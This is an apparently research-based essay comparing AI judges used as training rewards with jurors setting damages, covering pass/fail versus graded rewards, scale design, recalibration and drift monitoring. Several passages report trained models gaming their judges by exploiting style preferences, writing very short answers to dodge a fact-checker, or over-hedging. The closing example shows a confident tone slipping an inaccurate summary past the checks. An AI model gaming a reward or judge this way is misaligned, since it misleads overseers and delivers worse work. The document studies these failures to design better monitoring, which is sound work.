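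Cole's model of general improvement assumes that one underlying ability drives the scores on every criterion. It predicted changes better than assuming no change on MATH and SciBench, but worse on HealthBench. Cole suggests that medical questions are too varied, and that training improves scores on some criteria but not others. The failure on HealthBench limits what we can conclude about changes that resemble general improvement, but it doesn't affect the proof about stretching, which doesn't assume a single ability.

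Cole also found no natural example of a perfectly hidden exploit. Ten training runs that rewarded presentation and penalised sound reasoning all changed the verdicts in detectable ways. Four searches through answers produced during training found no set that combined lower accuracy with an invisible change. In one search, choosing answers for their presentation raised accuracy by 5.66 percentage points. Such exploits are possible in theory, but nobody has yet shown that ordinary training produces them.

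A stretch that changes no verdict also leaves a pass/fail reward unchanged, so training on that reward does not favor the stretch. It could still happen as a side effect of other changes. If the reward depended on the full score, a stretch would raise the reward for answers above the cutoff and lower it for answers below. Cole's proof is therefore a stronger argument for recording grades so that a developer can monitor them than for using grades as the reward.

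### The same reward in coarse and fine forms

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares training the same model on two versions of one reward. The judge gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, and the rest of the training was unchanged. The paper reports that ratings led to higher average test scores in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the two forms were equally good and the comparisons independent, ratings would do at least that well about 23% of the time. Ratings won seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, but only three of eight with the other judge.

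Ratings probably helped because they produced fewer ties. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, GRPO has no differences to learn from. If a model has a 5% chance of passing a task, a group of eight answers will contain no passes 66% of the time. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) addresses this problem by rewarding the share of a checklist that an answer satisfies, but notes that this can also reward incomplete answers.

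Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found an advantage for pass/fail rewards when training models to make fewer factual errors. A language model compared each answer with relevant web pages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. In longer answers from Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Qwen3-8B made far fewer claims overall after training, but in a test on biographies the number of correct claims hardly changed.

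They also tried a graded reward called VeriScore, the share of an answer's claims that web pages support. It reduced false claims almost as much, to 40.6%. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2, while pass/fail training lowered it to 53.9. Models trained on VeriScore tended to add irrelevant facts or make safe, general statements. The two rewards also differ in how facts are checked, so using a graded score instead of pass/fail may not explain the whole difference.

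In a closer comparison, the same checking model received almost the same instructions but gave a rating from 0 to 10. The trained model exploited the checker's preference for certain styles. This directly supports the hypothesis that graded judgments are more vulnerable to misleading style than yes-or-no verdicts, in a setting where training can amplify a small bias.

A cutoff alone did not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a cutoff of 0.5, it remained sensitive to style and the quality of answers still fell. The successful pass/fail reward could also be exploited. When the researchers weakened the penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model wrote very short answers, which gave the checker little to contradict.

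The benefit of ratings in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* may partly reflect its tests, which included HealthBench and ResearchQA. Both score answers with rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that models can improve on rubrics while their answers get worse according to judges without a rubric. Chen's team measured false claims and general quality separately, so they had a better chance of noticing such a decline.

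### Several levels instead of two

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, tested a compromise between exact scores and pass/fail verdicts. They argue that reward models are often oversensitive, giving different scores to equally good answers. For example, Novak Djokovic and Robert Farah are both correct answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. One popular reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who did not win that year, −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

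The method estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model several times with small parts of it randomly switched off. It then groups scores that can't reliably be told apart and gives every answer in a group the same reward. The number of groups can vary from one request to the next.

Two levels may be too few for the reward model in the Wimbledon example, judging by its results on a benchmark of questions with several correct answers. Its exact scores ranked a correct answer clearly above an incorrect one 99.2% of the time, but treated equally good answers as equal only 42.4% of the time. Splitting the scores into two levels at the median changed these figures to 67.6% and 60.4%. Grouping gave 97.4% and 52.5%, so it treated equally good answers as equal more often than the exact scores did and separated correct from incorrect answers almost as well.

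In one training experiment, researchers built a reward model that mainly favoured following instructions but also slightly favoured words like "possibly" and "maybe". With exact scores, the trained model used these words more and more, and eventually followed instructions less well. With grouped scores, it hedged less and kept most of its ability to follow instructions.

Viswanathan and colleagues then compared exact and grouped scores from four existing reward models, on three tests and with two training settings. Grouping gave better results in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and they found no clear difference in the other 14. But each average came from only three runs, so even a large loss could count as unclear. In one comparison, average accuracy on MATH was 51.6% with exact scores but 33.4% with grouped scores, because one run failed badly. Grouping may also slow learning, because it removes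 some real differences along with the false ones.

### When the extra detail is accurate

A finer reward has a clearer advantage when the measurement behind it is reliable. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained versions of a model to draw a box around an object in a picture. The graded reward was the overlap between this box and the correct one, while the pass/fail rewards required an overlap of more than 0.5 or 0.75. All versions did about equally well when the test required an overlap of 0.5. At stricter standards, the pass/fail versions fell behind, because a barely acceptable box had earned the same reward as a nearly perfect one. The graded version used a different training algorithm, which may explain part of the gap, but generating more answers per picture did not help the pass/fail versions catch up.

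Partial credit made less difference in programming. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared a reward for the share of tests a program passed with a reward for passing all of them. In its experiments, partial credit sped up early learning and slightly improved the final success rate on a single attempt, but it made the model less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. The two rewards led models to solve nearly the same training problems. It makes sense that grading helped more with boxes, because a slightly better box is a real improvement, while a program that fails one test is still wrong.

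A more detailed reward can do harm when it gives credit for the wrong thing. *Physics-R1* (2026) recommends a simple reward for correct answers to physics problems over one with five components. The five-part reward could give wrong answers credit for their mathematical formatting, which a model can improve without solving the problem. The two rewards also measured different things, so the comparison is not purely between coarse and fine scales.

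A third grade is useful only if judges can apply it consistently. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that already gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for criteria that require judgment, the same three values that Cole recommends. But *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) reports that AI judges agreed less with each other, and with human experts, about answers that "partially satisfied" a criterion. The developers therefore converted the three grades into two before using them as rewards. They could have kept the original grades for monitoring, since grades too unreliable for training can still help developers notice that scores are moving.

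## Tests of remedies for jurors and AI judges

AI judges disagree about what counts as partly satisfying a criterion, much as jurors disagree about how many dollars a severe injury is worth. Courts and developers can explain more clearly what the numbers mean, stop asking evaluators to choose the final number, or correct the numbers afterwards. But most tests of these remedies measure scatter or agreement with people, so a remedy can look successful without reducing drift.

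### Reference points

The gist model implies that a familiar figure could help jurors choose an amount. *From Meaning to Money* describes a 2015 test of this by Reyna and colleagues, using a car accident case in which the jury foreman suggested an amount. The foreman compared the amount with either the national median income or the cost of renovating the courtroom. Awards varied less with the income comparison than with the renovation comparison or no figure. Calling the amount large or small changed awards only when the foreman compared it with the renovation cost.

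Hans, Helm and Reyna followed this up in 2018 with 154 students and the same accident. Most of the students first said whether the award should be above or below a figure, which was either $50,000 or $1.5 million. The researchers described the figure as a median income (annual for the smaller figure, lifetime for the larger) or as the cost of renovations. A control group saw no figure. The average awards were:

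| Figure | Described as income | Described as renovation cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $78,483 | $80,117 |
| $1.5 million | $552,433 | $350,567 |

The size of the figure had a large effect, but the evidence that its meaning mattered is weaker. The gap between $552,433 and $350,567 could be due to chance. After the researchers controlled for differences between students, such as their opinions of the plaintiff and defendant, the size of the figure mattered significantly more when it was an income. This difference was not significant when they analysed the square roots of awards to limit the influence of a few very high ones. The large income figure also didn't bring awards closer together, as their standard deviation was about $820,000, compared with $429,000 for the large renovation figure.

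The trial consultant David Ball recommends more detailed guidance, in which the plaintiff's lawyer takes jurors through a scale of injuries. In *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions*, Hans, Reed and colleagues tested this approach in three experiments with 197 students, 476 online workers and 391 students. Participants read about a high-school athlete who returned to a game after a concussion without being examined and suffered another head injury. The symptoms were mild in one version and severe in the other.

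Some participants received no guidance. For others, the lawyer explained how to judge whether the injury was low, medium or high, based on how bad it was, how long it lasted and how much it interfered with the athlete's life. The lawyer then asked for a matching amount, either in words alone ("a great deal of money") or with figures. The figures were $25,000, $250,000 and $1 million in the first two experiments, and $250,000, $1 million and $5 million in the third. The third experiment also had a group that heard only a request for $5 million.

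Guidance with figures reduced scatter in all three experiments, but only for severe injuries. Words alone made no difference. The table shows how far awards for the severe injury typically lay from their group's average in the third experiment, after adjustment for the size of the award:

| Guidance | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|
| None | $2.17 million |
| Words only | $2.04 million |
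| Words and figures | $1.23 million |
| Request for $5 million only | $0.56 million |

The bare request reduced scatter the most, although it gave jurors no help in judging the injury. Hans and colleagues therefore warn that the figures may simply have worked as anchors. Better guidance should also have increased the difference between awards for mild and severe injuries, but it did not in any of the experiments. However, the two injuries were very different and jurors already distinguished them well without help, so guidance might be more useful for injuries closer in severity.

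The figures also changed the size of the awards. In the third experiment, the typical award (the average log award converted back into dollars) was about $27,000 with no guidance, $438,000 with words and figures, and $404,000 with the bare request. Among the online workers, who gave much higher awards without guidance, the lower set of figures seems to have reduced the average award, although the difference was not significant in log dollars. The same kind of guidance can evidently raise or lower awards, depending on which figures the lawyer chooses.

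Less scatter in jurors' awards is poor evidence of greater accuracy. Hans and colleagues cite an experiment by Bavli and Mozer in which telling jurors about awards in comparable cases reduced scatter whether or not the selection of cases was biased. Jurors' confidence isn't a reliable check either. Those who received words and figures felt more confident and found the decision easier, but their awards fitted the injuries no better.

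Researchers can check an AI judge's accuracy directly by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same text. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten models rated the toxicity of 521 sentences and the sentiment of 501. Compared with a minimal prompt, a long prompt with scored examples and a description of each point on the scale reduced the average bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but made almost no difference to sentiment ratings. The long prompt also told the models to reason step by step, so the examples may not explain the whole improvement.

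Guidance can also change yes-or-no verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked the same models whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions were right, with the correct answers supplied for comparison. With the long prompt, accuracy was about the same, but the share of mistakes that were wrong acceptances fell from 81% to 52%. The models had become stricter, as if the cutoff had risen, and checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

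### Letting a rule choose the amount

Sunstein and colleagues proposed that jurors decide only how severely a defendant deserves to be punished, and that a formula convert their answer into an amount of punitive damages. To build the formula, researchers would collect both punishment ratings and dollar awards from the general public for a set of standard cases. They could then estimate the public's median award at each level of punishment, accounting for the size of the firm. They might repeat the survey every five years as social norms changed.

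The jury could give a rating from 0 to 6, but Sunstein and colleagues preferred to have it compare the case with sample cases. Jurors might receive ten cases, in no particular order and with no dollar amounts, and decide whether the defendant on trial behaved worse than the defendant in each one. The jury's score would be the number of less serious cases plus one. A defendant who behaved worse than six of the ten would score 7 on a scale from 1 to 11.

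A jury inclined to find everything outrageous would also be outraged by the sample cases, so comparing its own case with them should cancel out much of its harshness. But whoever chooses the sample cases can influence the result. Ten appalling cases would make an ordinary wrongdoer look mild and lower the award. Jurors might also disagree with the official ranking of the samples.

The Texas experiment provides some support for the proposal, because juries' punishment ratings predicted the public's median award better than juries' dollar awards did. However, those jurors had no formula to exploit. If a real jury knew that a rating of 5 produced $2 million and a 6 produced $4 million, it could choose 6 to award $4 million, whatever it thought of the defendant's conduct. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that jury instructions might counter it.

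A fixed formula would prevent a lawyer's request from affecting how ratings are converted into dollars, but drift in the ratings would still change the award. Among the Phoenix juries, awards roughly doubled with each extra point in the punishment rating. If a formula also doubled the award with each point, an irrelevant remark that raised the rating by half a point would raise the award by about 41%.

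Sunstein and colleagues also describe a version in which judges, legislators or a commission choose the amounts, because jurors don't know how a given sum would affect a company. If a judge chooses the amount separately in each case, anchors could affect it again. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making* lists damage caps and the sentence in the previous case among the numbers that might influence judges. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by fixing the conversion in advance.

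A developer can divide the work similarly by having an AI judge report grades and a short program convert them into decisions. The program applies the same cutoff every time, and the developer can change it without rerunning the judge. But drift in the grades still affects the decisions. In the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, low prior scores led to more rejections in this way.

Comparisons with sample cases may work less well for AI judges than for jurors. Tripathi and colleagues found that misleading style reversed AI judges' preferences more often when they compared answers directly than when they scored each answer separately. Comparing each new answer with ten reference answers could therefore reduce the effect of a judge's general harshness but increase the effect of style.

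The developer could also leave the cutoff out of the prompt, so that the judge can't adjust a grade to produce a particular decision. This is a reasonable precaution, but it is based on an analogy with hiding the conversion formula from jurors, not on an experiment.

### Scale length, labels and direction

Sunstein and colleagues worried that jurors using a short rating scale would give all very serious cases the top rating and so be unable to distinguish among them. A long scale, however, might bring back some of the problems of dollar amounts. They did not compare scales of different lengths, but researchers have done so with AI judges.

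For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six models score 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with a statistic that equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when one set is consistently higher. Agreement between the average human and model scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

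The advantage of the 0–5 scale was small and did not hold for every task. Agreement was highest on 0–100 for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings, and on 0–10 for open-ended conversation. The scale also affected the human scores. The six men agreed with each other less on 0–10 than on 0–5, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The weaker result for 0–10 may therefore come partly from the people, not only the models. Li and colleagues also allowed fractions on every scale, so they tested the range of the numbers, not how many different answers a judge could give.

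Vaugrante and Hagendorff kept the human ratings on a 1–7 scale and changed only the scale that the models used. They combined four scales with three levels of detail in the prompt, making twelve designs. After conversion to the 1–7 scale, the average bias was 0.08 points for models that used 0–1 or 0–100, and 0.15 for those that used 1–7 or −3 to 3. They did not test 0–5, so this result doesn't contradict the previous one, but it doesn't support the idea that shorter scales are generally better.

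The meaning of the labels seems to matter more than the length of the scale. Models that used a −3 to 3 scale rated sentences an average of 0.31 points more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models treated 0 as neutral rather than as the middle of the scale. A harmless sentence rated 0 for this reason becomes a 4 out of 7 after conversion. Changing only the scale shifted the bias of one combination of model and prompt by 0.93 points. When the −3 to 3 scale was excluded, changing scales made an average difference of only 0.07 points in toxicity ratings. Much of the benefit of more detailed prompts came from reducing this problem.

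The direction of a scale can affect scores. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the descriptions of quality the same but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6. If a judge followed the descriptions, its converted scores should have matched its original ones, apart from its usual inconsistency, which the researchers measured by repeating the original prompt.

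Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in 97.7% of summary ratings when researchers repeated the prompt, but in only 80.8% when they reversed the scale. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement about four times as much as GPT-5.4's, although the two models had similar agreement after reversal. Across seven models and five sets of tasks, reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations. For six of the seven models, reversal affected judgments of whether a summary matched its source less than judgments on the other two summary criteria, perhaps because the judge can check each claim against the text.

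Kim and colleagues then averaged the scores from both directions. The average agreed with human ratings better than a single score did in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. On tasks where one of two answers was correct, averaging improved accuracy in 17 of 21 combinations. Most gains were small, and some of the benefit may have come from using two scores instead of one rather than from reversing the scale. The researchers did not test yes-or-no verdicts, but Huang's experiment on moral dilemmas suggests that those can also depend on the direction of the question.

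None of these scale experiments tested resistance to manipulation. Li's team measured agreement with human scores on ordinary text, as did Vaugrante and Hagendorff, and Kim's team also measured consistency when the numbers changed places. A judge can agree closely with people on ordinary answers and still give extra points for a confident tone. If people also favour that tone, higher agreement could mean more drift.

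### Recalibrating against human scores

A judge can also be much harsher than people even when its scale isn't the cause. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit published in August 2026, Sunkavalli had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, graded from 0 to 1,000, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. On the English essays, the gap was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human graders typically differed by about 1%.

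Correlations did not reveal these differences, because a correlation stays the same when a model marks every essay lower by the same amount. Each model's scores for the Portuguese essays correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the models looked about equally good, although a harsher one could fail many more students.

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer models in five pairs, four of them successive versions from the same family. The average score changed in all five, by as much as 133 points, or 13% of the scale. A school that switched to the newer model from one year to the next could mistake the change for a decline in students' writing. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same when a model became harsher or more lenient.

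Recalibration uses a sample of essays with human scores to correct a model's scores. In the simplest version, if the model gives the sample an average of 520 points and people give it an average of 600, recalibration adds 80 points to every later score. Sunkavalli found that a sample of 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that recalibration can remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a model wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. Recalibration also removed the apparent 133-point decline.

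But a correction that applies equally to all essays can't remove a bias that affects only some of them. If a model gives flowery essays 40 extra points, they still have that advantage after every essay gains 80 points. Recalibrating to human scores also reproduces any error that the human graders share.

Sunkavalli tested a monitor that detects changes between model versions by scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new models. It detected four of the five changes. Detecting the fifth, which was the smallest, would have required about 100 essays. Using the same essays helps because differences in their quality cancel out. The uncertainty in the average change shrinks with the square root of the number of essays, so with 100 essays the monitor can detect a change less than half as large as it can with 20.

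Averaging two runs of the same model was enough to make its scores highly repeatable, but it didn't correct a tendency to score too high or too low. Averaging different models can cancel some of their biases. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three models, the average deviation from human ratings fell by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment.

Courts can't recalibrate a jury in this way, because it normally decides one case and then disbands. They can only review its award afterwards. Hans and colleagues describe a New York law that requires judges to compare an award with those in similar cases to decide whether it "deviates materially" from reasonable compensation. But it is unclear how judges choose those cases, and the judges may replace the jury's intuition with their own.

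### A protocol for an AI judge

The company that uses one model to summarise medical articles and another to check the summaries for accuracy could combine the remedies in eight steps, though the full combination is untested. For each remedy, "tested" means that researchers have measured it on some task, not necessarily on medical summaries.

1. Leave earlier scores, verdicts and attempt numbers out of the prompt. **Tested:** Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning to ignore them was not a reliable substitute.
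2. Ask about accuracy in a separate request from other qualities, such as clarity. **Tested on essays:** Sunkavalli found that separate requests halved the tendency for one general impression to affect every score.
3. Score each summary from 0 to 5 with a description of every point, then reverse the scale, convert the second score back and average the two. **Tested for agreement with people**, but not for resistance to misleading cues.
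4. Do the same with two other models. **Tested** on toxicity and sentiment ratings.
5. Have people score 50 other summaries, and use them to correct each model's average. **Tested on essays.**
6. Average the three corrected scores and apply a cutoff that the prompts don't mention. Keep the scores as well as the decisions. **Inferred** from the proposal for punitive damages and from the evidence that pass/fail results can hide changes in scores.
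7. Score a fixed set of 20 summaries again whenever a model changes, or 100 if small shifts matter. **Tested on essays.** Running the same check on a regular schedule would also catch changes that the provider doesn't announce.
8. Rewrite a sample of summaries in a more confident or wordy style without changing their claims, and compare the results with plain repeats. The comparison is a **tested** way to measure drift. Sending summaries near the cutoff to a human reviewer is **inferred** from the cutoff model.

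Suppose the cutoff is 4.0 and the three models give a new summary these scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Reversed scale, converted back | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Correction from human scores | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Corrected score | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The corrections lower the overall average from 4.0 to 3.7, so the summary fails instead of passing. But if the summarising model adopts a more confident tone that raises all three scores by 0.3, the same inaccurate summary would reach 4.0 and pass. The monitor in step 7 wouldn't detect this, because its 20 summaries haven't changed. The company would need to repeat step 8 with new summaries, especially after training the summarising model on the judges' scores.
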